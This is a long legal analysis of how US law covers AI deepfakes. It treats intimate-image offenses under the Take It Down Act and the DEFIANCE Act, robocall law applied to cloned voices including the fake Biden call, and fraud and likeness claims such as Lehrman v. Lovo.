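The Act does not criminalize making an intimate deepfake. Every offense in the text involves publishing an image or threatening to publish it, although the post on Eric Goldman's blog lists "creation" among the things the Act criminalizes. Someone who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result private commits no crime under the Act, and Yelderman reads it this way too. Yelderman notes, however, that a pornographic image of a real, identifiable minor is illegal even if nobody publishes it.

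The Act also does not cover a man who passes his phone around a bar to show the image, because he hasn't used an online service to publish it. Sending the image to one friend is harder to classify because Congress did not define "publish". The 2022 civil statute uses the broader word "disclose", which it defines to include transferring an image or making it accessible, so a defendant could argue that Congress deliberately chose a narrower word for the Act.

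The Act covers threats better. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate, coerce or extort someone, or to cause mental distress, carries up to 18 months in prison, or 30 months if the target is a minor. The threat itself can be made offline, but the threatened publication must be online, so a threat to mail printed fakes to someone's employer is left to ordinary extortion and harassment law.

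New South Wales had similar problems. Gotsis identified three gaps in the state's law as of April 2025. No offense covered making a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult. Threatening someone in person with such a deepfake might be lawful, and so might showing it to another person. The state's offenses dated from 2017 and concerned recording and distributing intimate images, so whether those two acts were lawful could depend on whether someone had altered a real image or generated a new one. Australia's national offenses, added in 2024, did not close these gaps because they applied only to material sent over the internet or a similar service.

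The neighboring state of Victoria had prohibited producing, distributing or threatening to distribute intimate images of adults since 2022, under a definition that covers deepfakes. A legislature can therefore make creation an offense, but whether it should is harder to decide. Such an offense covers people who never share the images they make, and police would often learn of those images only by searching a device. However, someone who makes a fake can share it in seconds, and an offense limited to publication gives police no reason to act before then.

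### Suing the maker and the toolmaker

The Act does not expressly let victims sue. After a conviction, the court must order restitution and the forfeiture of any proceeds, but it can order neither if prosecutors decline the case. The 2022 statute lets victims sue for $150,000 or their actual losses, but courts have not settled whether it covers fakes.

NAAG presents arguments for and against reading the federal civil claim to cover deepfakes. In 2025, Congress created separate crimes for real images and forgeries and left the civil statute unchanged, which suggests that the civil claim covers only real images. But Congress also defined a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the civil statute. Some states, including New York, let deepfake victims sue under state law, so the remedy gap is narrower there.

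The Act also has no provision on supplying a tool that makes intimate deepfakes. CyberScoop reports that its criminal penalties would apply only to the people who prompted Grok, not to the company or to Musk. That may be wrong about xAI, because the offenses apply to "any person", which in federal law normally includes companies, and Grok's own account posted the images. Ari Waldman, a law professor, told Axios, in *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags*, that the company and its users could both be liable. It would be hard to prove that xAI "knowingly" published a particular image that its software had generated and posted automatically. A user might argue that they only asked for the image and Grok published it.

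In civil cases, the dispute is over Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for user content. Jain sees a good argument that it does not protect xAI, because Grok helped to create the images. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the statute, says that it does not cover content that chatbots generate. Yelderman considers X immune from civil claims as the platform that carried the images, but calls Grok's own liability an open question.

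The removal duty does little about private tools. Grok's standalone app is probably not a covered platform, since it isn't mainly a forum for users' content, and an image that stays in a private session hasn't been published on any platform. Minnesota has since banned "nudification" technology itself, and the European Union has banned AI systems that make such images. xAI sued to block the Minnesota law, and in July 2026 Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, argued that xAI had a good case because the law was so broad.

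### What general law already covers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, defends a narrow approach in *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco*. It accepts that bikini images can do serious harm without meeting the federal definition, but argues that people who use them to intimidate or humiliate others may already be breaking harassment and cyberstalking laws. American civil rights law also covers sexual harassment at work and in schools. For images that these laws don't cover, the foundation warns that vague or overbroad speech rules carry their own risks and that a free society will not outlaw everything distasteful.

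Some evidence suggests that Congress wants to keep the line at nudity and explicit sexual content. On January 13, 2026, while the Grok images were widely in the news, the Senate passed a bill on intimate deepfakes that kept the same basic definition. Senators may have been unwilling to reopen an agreed text, but a wider definition would also be difficult to write. A ban on fake pictures of people in swimwear would apply to a satirist who put a senator in a bikini, and a ban on "sexualized" images would invite the vagueness challenges that helped defeat California's election law.

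General law is weakest against the most unusual feature of the Grok episode, which was that many strangers on X could each make one request about the same woman. She would experience the requests as a campaign, but federal cyberstalking law requires a course of conduct, meaning more than one act, so perhaps none of the users would count as stalkers. Workplace and school rules wouldn't help her unless the users were colleagues or classmates. She might sue for defamation or for the misuse of her likeness, but she would have to identify the users first, and a bikini picture that everyone knows is fake makes a weak defamation case.

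ITIF's argument is stronger for children. Federal law on child sexual abuse material can apply to images without nudity, and courts use a set of factors called the Dost test to decide which images are sexually exploitative. According to Pfefferkorn, the law has covered altered images of real children for about 30 years. The boundary is still uncertain, since Yelderman doubts that a picture of a minor in a bikini would qualify under current case law. But Masnick reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them.

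### Enforcement since May 2026

The criminal offenses took effect as soon as the Act became law, and the first conviction came in April 2026. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio, had used real and AI-generated sexual images to harass many victims and had more than 100 AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

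Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that the court sentenced Strahler in September to 15 years. That sentence covers all of the charges, and the Act allows at most two or three years for each publication offense, so the older laws probably account for much of it. This fits ITIF's view of how much general law can do. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, the case did not test the limits of the Act's definitions.

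On May 20, the day after the removal duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters urging a dozen websites to comply, according to Newsroom America. The Justice Department went further in June and seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints site if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline.

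The major platforms have all set up ways to request removal, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, but outsiders can't see how they decide what to remove. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the removal duty works or how often platforms take down lawful images. Advocates told Axios that strong compliance would require court cases.

Enforcement may also fall short. Experts told Michigan Public, in *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. Two other problems are unrelated to how Congress defined an intimate image. Pfefferkorn pointed out in January that the government had moved many child-exploitation investigators to immigration work, and Jain questioned whether the administration would enforce the law against Musk, a political ally.

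### The DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed in January, would give victims of intimate deepfakes a clear federal right to sue anyone who knowingly shared a fake without consent, or who made or held one intending to share it. They could also sue anyone who "solicited and received" one, as many Grok users did.

Making a fake and keeping it would also be enough, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that the person shown had not consented and was likely to suffer harm. Damages would be $150,000, rising to $250,000 in cases linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, or the victim's actual losses plus the defendant's profits. A label saying the image is fake would be no defense. The bill also corrects the misplaced phrase about sexually explicit conduct, which would remove one objection to Pfefferkorn's reading.

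The bill would not close the bikini gap, though, because a fake would still have to be an intimate visual depiction. Its effect on toolmakers is less certain. ITIF supports the bill because it targets the people who make and spread images, not the platforms that carry them. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024, arguing that platforms could face a flood of lawsuits even if they tried in good faith to remove deepfakes.

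The DEFIANCE Act has not become law, although at least one online tracker lists it as signed in 2024. The 2024 version stalled in the House that July, and the current one has stalled there too. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton went to the Capitol on November 17, 2026, to ask for a vote. The House had not held one by December 2, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that if the House adjourns in December without voting, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

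## Robocall law and cloned voices

Legislatures wrote most election and intimate-image laws with deepfakes in mind, but the main federal statute on phone calls in a cloned voice, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), dates from 1991. Congress passed it because people were tired of automated calls. The Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" and does not mention AI. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, declared that this phrase covers AI-generated voices.

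### What callers must do

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* contains two main prohibitions on these voices. Nobody may use one in a call to a cell phone, an emergency line or a hospital patient's room, or to deliver a message in a call to a home line. Both have exceptions for emergencies and for people who have given "prior express consent". Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller acted knowingly.

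Both prohibitions apply whatever the caller says. A call that uses a cloned voice needs consent whether it gives a shop's correct opening hours or false information about an election. In this respect the Act is broader than the election deepfake laws, which have conditions about candidates, dates and intent.

Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded". In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It also refused to exempt systems that supposedly do the job of a live agent. It relied on its 2020 ruling that the Act covers calls made with soundboards, which let an employee respond by playing recorded clips, even though the employee is present. The FCC saw no reason to treat conversational AI differently.

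A company that wants to call people with an AI voice must therefore get their consent first and identify itself at the start of the message. If the call advertises something, the company must also offer a way to opt out of future calls, and FCC rules require the consent to be in writing. The ruling allows AI-voice calls that meet these conditions, although the FCC announced it under the title "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

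The ruling took effect on February 8, 2024, only 18 days after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC could act faster than legislatures usually do because it had opened an inquiry the previous November and had already written that voice cloning appeared to fall within the Act. According to Locke Lord's *FCC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Telephone Calls Under TCPA* (2024), 26 state attorneys general supported the ruling, and the FCC recorded no opposition from commenters. The FCC also had a broad phrase to interpret. Texas's election deepfake law refers to "video", so an agency in charge of it could not have extended it to audio by interpretation.

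### The fake Biden call

The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) describes how the New Hampshire call came about. Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in which he used "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". A street magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs software. On January 21, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling company hired by Kramer placed 9,581 calls. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was encouraging voters to write in Biden's name and knew nothing about the calls.

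Regulators, prosecutors and voters tested this one act against a surprising number of laws.

| Law | What it prohibits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something | FCC fined Kramer $6 million |
| FCC rules on caller ID authentication | Vouching wrongly for a caller's number | Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million |
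| New Hampshire voter suppression law | Knowingly trying to deter someone from voting with deceptive information | Jury acquitted Kramer on 11 counts |
| New Hampshire candidate impersonation law | Placing a call and falsely claiming to be a candidate | Jury acquitted Kramer on 11 counts |
| TCPA | Calling with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent | Court held Kramer liable to three voters |
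| Voting Rights Act | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters | Court held Kramer liable |
| Two New Hampshire laws on political calls | Leaving out who sent a recorded message; misrepresenting a call's origin | Court held Kramer liable to three voters |

None of these laws requires proof that AI made the voice. If Kramer had paid a human impressionist to record the script, his legal position would have been much the same.

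The $6 million fine was for the false caller ID. The FCC set a base penalty of $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It noted that a caller ID violation doesn't depend on the content of the call, though it treated the imitation of Biden as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive voters.

Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of violating the TCPA. Kramer's calls had made the agency's recent ruling on AI voices look urgent, but they were probably unlawful without it. They played a recording, so they used a "prerecorded voice" whether or not the voice was also artificial. The FCC had already used the TCPA to fine two other men about $5.1 million over a 2020 voter suppression scheme that relied on robocalls.

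Lingo's settlement also concerned caller ID. Phone companies attach a rating to each call to show how sure they are that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, which the FCC said made other companies less likely to detect the false number. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) reports that the settlement halved a proposed $2 million penalty and required Lingo to verify each customer's identity and line of business. Those checks would work equally well against a spoofed call in a human voice.

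### The acquittal

Kramer admitted organizing the calls but told the jury he meant them as a warning about AI. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) describes the defense's two legal arguments.

First, the defense argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law did not apply. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its usual early place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. The statute prohibits using deceptive information to deter people "from voting". The judge accepted as fact that the state had held a primary election as defined by law, but jurors were free to reject that conclusion, according to News-Press NOW. The judge also let them hear about the party's dispute because it was relevant to Kramer's motive and intent.

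The defense also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden had stayed off the ballot and won through write-in votes. The New Hampshire Statutes' *Impersonation of Candidates* applies to a person who places a call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Prosecutors could answer that Biden was plainly running for president. But the wording also fits awkwardly because Kramer never spoke on the calls and another company placed them.

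In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer writes that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense, but juries don't give reasons. They may have accepted both arguments, or they may have believed Kramer's account of the warning and doubted that the state had proved he knowingly tried to stop people from voting. The verdict does not interpret either statute for later cases, so it is weak evidence of a gap in the statutes' scope, although elements like "candidate" also cause problems in election deepfake laws.

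In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended holding Kramer liable on every claim brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. His acquittal didn't bar the civil claims, because they relied on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. All three voters had realized that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted, but a TCPA claim doesn't require that a call deceive anyone.

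The recommended damages were $7,500 per voter, including $1,500 under the TCPA. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. The case therefore shows that these laws could apply to a cloned voice, but it didn't test that application against a defense.

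The court entered judgment in November 2025 and barred Kramer from repeating the conduct nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). Collecting the money is an enforcement problem that a wider definition of "voice" would not solve.

### What the phone rule leaves out

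A scammer can speak live while software converts the sound into someone else's voice. The FCC's main reason for calling cloned voices artificial does not fit this case, because a person is speaking. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the ruling depends on whether a real person is talking in real time. But the sound the listener hears is synthetic, and the FCC also mentioned technology that makes it seem as though a real person "is speaking on the call". The statute supports either reading, since "artificial" could describe the sound or the speaker.

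Voice notes are more clearly outside the Act, at least in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee texted Jacob Howard a video of Ivanka Trump that he had to tap to play. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the text was a "call" and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. Howard still lost, 2-1, because the Act covers such a voice only when someone uses it to begin a call. A cloned voice note sent by text that plays only when tapped would presumably be treated the same way.

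Judge Rawlinson, dissenting, accused the majority of adding words to the statute. In *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026), the privacy group EPIC, which had supported Howard, called the result a new exemption. The distinction looks weak when applied to voicemail. The majority agreed that the Act covers a robocall left as a voicemail, even though people usually have to play those too.

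The decision may have opened another gap. The majority wrote that a live caller who then offers to play a recording has not begun the call with a prerecorded voice. By the same logic, the law might not cover a call that a person starts and then hands to an AI.

Whether the Act covers a call made through an app depends on how the call reaches its target. The Act's main prohibitions cover home telephone lines and numbers "assigned to" a cellular service. A call between two accounts on a video meeting or gaming service uses neither. Some messaging apps identify users by their cell phone numbers, so a plaintiff could argue that the Act covers calls on those apps, but the calls still go to an app account over the internet.

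The TCPA's prohibition does not apply if the person who answers has consented to the call. When a customer agrees to automated calls from a retailer, the retailer can use the cloned voice of a famous actor, and the TCPA does not require the actor's permission. FCC rules also allow some calls without the customer's consent. For example, a tax-exempt nonprofit can make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home line in 30 days, provided it honors requests to stop.

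These gaps matter less when the caller is after money, since voice fraud is illegal however the voice reaches the victim.

### After *McLaughlin*

In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened every FCC interpretation of the TCPA, including the one on AI voices. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* was a junk fax case in which the trial court had treated as binding the FCC's decision that the Act did not cover faxes received through online services. The justices held, six to three, that trial courts must interpret the statute themselves and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

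The FCC's AI ruling remains in place. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp* explains that a trial court that disagrees with an FCC order decides the case before it under its own reading of the law, without striking down the order. The same AI call could therefore be lawful in one court and unlawful in another.

Appeals courts have already departed from the FCC on other points. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that consent to a prerecorded telemarketing call can be oral, although the FCC requires it in writing. The decision applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026). The court's reasoning concerned prerecorded calls in general, so a company in those states can probably rely on oral consent for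 an AI voice too.

In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that text messages are not "telephone calls" for private lawsuits under the do-not-call provisions of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. According to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls" for Private TCPA*, the court relied on what the term meant to the public in 1991, because nobody sent a text message until 1992. The decision does not cover the Act's section on artificial voices. The Ninth Circuit had decided in January, without deferring to the FCC, that a text is a call under that section.

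A defendant could apply the Seventh Circuit's method to AI voices and argue that in 1991 an "artificial voice" meant a robotic one, not a convincing copy of a human voice. The law firm Troutman expects such challenges because it is unclear whether a generated version of a real person's voice is "artificial".

TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* finds no viable argument that an AI voice isn't "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. It concedes that an AI that composes its replies in real time may not be "prerecorded", but the Act says "artificial *or* prerecorded", so one is enough. It relies partly on the technology being named artificial intelligence, which proves little, because a label for software doesn't settle the meaning of a 1991 statute. Two other facts support the conclusion better. Machines could already synthesize speech in 1991, so Congress had something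 to refer to, whereas text messages did not yet exist. And in 2023, before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound "originated by artificial intelligence".

Courts will therefore probably keep treating fully generated voices as artificial, whatever the FCC does. It is much less certain how they will treat live voice changers, because a person produces the original speech. The FCC could issue another ruling to cover voice changers, but trial courts would no longer have to follow it. The agency also may not try, because although it proposed further rules on AI-generated calls in August 2024, according to Perkins Coie, Insurance Journal reported in December 2025 that the agency had since shown signs of moving toward looser regulation.

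## Fraud, fake endorsements and other commercial uses

The laws described so far usually don't cover deepfakes used to make money. Election deepfake laws don't apply when a scammer uses a senator's face to sell worthless cryptocurrency, because the scammer isn't trying to influence an election. Intimate-image laws don't apply when a company sells copies of an actor's voice. The robocall statute covers some fraudulent calls, but perhaps not those in which a person speaks live through a voice changer.

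The law can cover these uses for some of the people involved but not others. The cryptocurrency scam is a serious crime under laws that don't mention AI, so the gap for its victims is mostly in enforcement. The person whose face or voice the scammer copied may have no claim of their own. The companies that supplied the software or sold the advertising space may have had no duty to prevent the scam.

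### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and for 2025 it counted AI-related complaints for the first time. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the roughly one million complaints IC3 received and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

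| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
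| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

The label "AI Related" means only that the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime and an adjusted loss. They can apply the label without establishing that the criminal used AI.

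The true figure may well be higher. Someone fooled by a good voice clone may never learn that it was fake, and an unknown number of victims never report the crime, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The FBI also argues that the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't show this, since many investment scams may not use AI.

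The label can also include fraud committed without AI. If a scammer offers shares in a fictional AI trading program, the victim will probably mention AI, and the complaint will qualify even if a human wrote every message. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but the label is not confirmation that the scammers used AI.

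The count also covers more than deepfakes. The FBI describes scammers who use chatbots to write romantic scripts or hold thousands of slightly different conversations, as well as scammers who fake videos of celebrities. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is one of the few figures specific to cloned voices, and it is small. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, well short of the headline totals, so the shares in the table are approximate.

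People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, about $352 million.

### What fraud law already covers

Federal prosecutors would usually charge a deepfake investment scam as wire fraud. They must prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception, intended to defraud, and used an interstate or international electronic communication to carry it out. The lie must also be material, meaning it could influence the victim's decision. The scheme doesn't have to succeed. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution.

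Nothing in that list depends on how the defendant made the lie convincing, so a cloned voice, a human impressionist and a forged letter sent by email all qualify.

Fake endorsements of genuine products are a harder case because the customer may receive what the advertisement described. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money through a material lie can commit wire fraud without intending to cause the victim a net financial loss. A seller who fakes a doctor's endorsement of a real vitamin pill could therefore be guilty if the endorsement mattered to buyers.

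Identity theft law adds a second charge. Using another person's "means of identification" to commit certain other crimes is a federal crime, and the statute defines the term to include names and unique biometric data such as a voice print. Aggravated identity theft adds two years to the sentence for wire fraud. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited that charge to cases where the misuse of identity is at the crux of the crime. An advertisement that works only because a senator seems to be speaking probably meets that test.

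Posing as a federal officer to obtain something of value is a separate offense. In *Lamar v. United States* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David Lamar, a Wall Street speculator who had pretended to be a congressman over the telephone. Prosecutors could use the current version of the law against someone who does the same with a voice clone.

The FTC can act too, under an impersonation rule that took effect in April 2024. The rule prohibits falsely posing as a government body or a business, or as one of its officers, and falsely claiming its endorsement. The FTC can sue violators in federal court for civil penalties and refunds for victims. The rule probably covers someone posing as a senator or chief executive, but not someone posing as a victim's grandson to ask for bail money.

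In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of any individual, citing AI deepfakes as a reason. It had not adopted the extension by mid-2025. Posing as somebody's grandson to get money is already fraud, and also a deceptive practice under the FTC's main statute. The extension would mostly give the FTC a faster route to refunds, so this is a remedy gap.

### When the injured person is the one copied

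Fraud law protects the person who loses money. The person whose voice or face the scammer used has usually lost nothing that fraud law recognizes, so they must rely on the right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's identity. State law governs this right, and it varies considerably from state to state.

New York prohibits using the name, picture, likeness or voice of "any living person" for advertising or trade without written consent, so a schoolteacher has the same claim as a film star. Pennsylvania's statute limits the claim to people whose name or likeness has "commercial value", which it defines as an interest developed through the investment of time, effort and money. A schoolteacher who has never tried to profit from being recognizable would struggle to meet that definition, although other privacy claims might help.

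Even the New York law applies only to uses for advertising or trade, so it doesn't cover a neighbor who clones the teacher's voice to make her say something foolish and plays the recording to friends.

Courts have dealt with imitated voices before. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which a former backup singer imitated her. California's likeness statute covered only the use of a person's actual voice, so the court relied on judge-made law. The court limited its holding to professional singers with distinctive and widely known voices.

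### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

A New York case shows that a voice clone can raise claims under many kinds of general law, though few of them may fit. In 2019 and 2020 two voice actors, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman, sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr. Sage's buyer said the recordings were "test scripts for radio ads" for internal use, and paid $400. Lehrman's buyer promised to use his only for research, and paid $1,200. Both buyers turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs.

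The actors later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of both their voices, under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned".

In July 2025 the trial judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025) decided which claims could go forward. At that stage he had to take the actors' account as true.

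| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York likeness law | Survived | Covers commercial use of a living person's voice |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages restricted how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright: Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used the recording itself in its marketing |
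| Copyright: training on the recordings | Failed, but the actors could amend it | Too little detail about the training |
| Copyright: the cloned speech | Failed | Copyright protects a recording, and others may imitate its sound |
| Trademark: false association | Failed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Federal false advertising | Failed | Having a license is not a quality of the product |
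| Fraud | Failed | No out-of-pocket loss, and the claim repeated the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | The likeness law displaces them |

The fraud result is the most surprising. The actors said that Lovo had lied to get their voices, which sounds like fraud in the ordinary sense. But New York limits fraud damages to what the victim actually lost, and excludes what the victim might otherwise have earned. Lovo had paid the two actors the agreed price, and their complaint was that a machine could now do their jobs in their own voices. General fraud law therefore did not help them, although it is very broad in a criminal case against an investment scammer.

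The trademark claim failed for a reason that would affect ordinary people even more. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, even if its owner isn't a celebrity. But a completely unknown person can't bring a false endorsement claim, because listeners wouldn't think a stranger was endorsing anything.

Lovo's main argument against the likeness claim relied on the canon that naming one thing implies excluding others. New York had passed a law in 2021 on digital replicas of dead people, and Lovo argued that by naming the dead, the legislature had left out the living. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already said in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the older law, so the legislature had no need to mention living people again. He also applied the principle that general terms in a statute cover later technology, so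 "voice" included a cloned voice, much as the FCC read "artificial voice" in the 1991 robocall statute to include one.

The Supreme Court read the statute in *McBoyle* more narrowly, but that was a criminal case and the statute listed kinds of vehicle. The actors brought a civil claim under New York's likeness law, which names no technologies. That might encourage drafters who want a law to last, but Lovo's argument shows that each specific rule a legislature adds about AI gives defendants a new reason to say the old general rule doesn't apply.

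The likeness law's one-year time limit could also have barred the claim, since Lovo had publicized the clones more than a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, which could count as republication.

Two of the surviving claims depended on how Lovo had behaved. If it had taken the voices from a podcast, the actors would have had no contract to enforce, and if it had never promised commercial rights to its customers, the consumer claim would have disappeared. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP, rejecting TM and (most) copyright theories* (2025), a legal blog post, emphasizes the right of publicity (ROP). Someone whose voice a stranger copies from the internet would probably have only that claim left.

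The actors have not yet received any money from the case. They filed a new complaint at the end of July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case in May 2026. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and says its software drew on "1000s of voices". The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission, so even a complete victory might bring each person very little.

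### Toolmakers and advertising platforms

Lovo was an unusually easy target because it sold the clones itself. Many voice-cloning tools let customers upload a recording of anyone. The maker of such a tool commits wire fraud, or aids it, only if it intends to help the scheme. Knowing that some customers are probably scammers, without knowing which ones, is unlikely to be enough. No proceeding over the fake Biden robocall was brought against ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice.

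The FTC's 2024 proposal would have changed this by banning the supply of goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that the customer would use them for unlawful impersonation. "Reason to know" is a much lower standard than intent, and a toolmaker could plausibly meet it by ignoring obvious signs of misuse. The FTC had not adopted this part of the proposal by mid-2025 either.

Advertising platforms have more contact with the victims, since they choose who sees a scam and take payment for showing it. Section 230 generally protects them even for paid ads, but the protection has limits. In June 2024, a federal judge in California declined to dismiss Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's lawsuit against Meta over cryptocurrency scams on Facebook that used his image. Forrest had alleged that Meta's advertising tools helped shape the scam ads, and if so, Meta might have contributed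 to the content itself.

That ruling decided only whether the case could continue. Forrest also had a famous face and the money for years of litigation. A retired couple who lost their savings to the same advertisement would have to show that Meta owed them a duty of care, and it is far from obvious that it did.

### One cloned voice, five uses

Suppose someone clones the voice of a U.S. senator who is running for re-election. Neither the senator nor anyone who hears the cloned voice has consented.

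| Use of the voice | AI-specific law | General law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall two days before the election, telling supporters to stay home | Election deepfake laws in Minnesota and Maryland probably apply; Texas's covers only video | Robocall statute; voter suppression law; caller ID law if the number is false | Enforcement |
| Political advertisement a year earlier, with invented insults to farmers | Usually none, because of time limits; Maryland's law applies only with harm to a voter | Defamation, if the maker knew the words were false or recklessly ignored it | Scope in most states |
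| Advertisement for a fake cryptocurrency | None of the laws described so far | Wire fraud; identity theft; impersonating a federal officer; FTC impersonation rule; right of publicity | Enforcement |
| Live call asking the senator's bank to move money | None of the laws described so far | Bank fraud; wire fraud; identity theft | Enforcement |
| Private voice note to one acquaintance, as a joke | None of the laws described so far | Probably none | Scope, perhaps deliberately |

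Newer likeness laws in some states could change the last three rows. The robocall statute is in the general column because it doesn't depend on the use of AI.

The robocall statute probably wouldn't cover the live call, even if a court decided that a voice changer produces an "artificial voice", because the relevant prohibitions don't protect a bank's business landline. This hardly matters to a prosecutor, who can charge bank fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 30 years in prison.

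The senator does care who pays for the mistake. Under U.S. payment law, a bank often has to refund the money if a scammer uses a cloned voice to make a transfer that the customer never authorized. But if the scammer uses the cloned voice to persuade the customer to send the money, the bank usually owes nothing.

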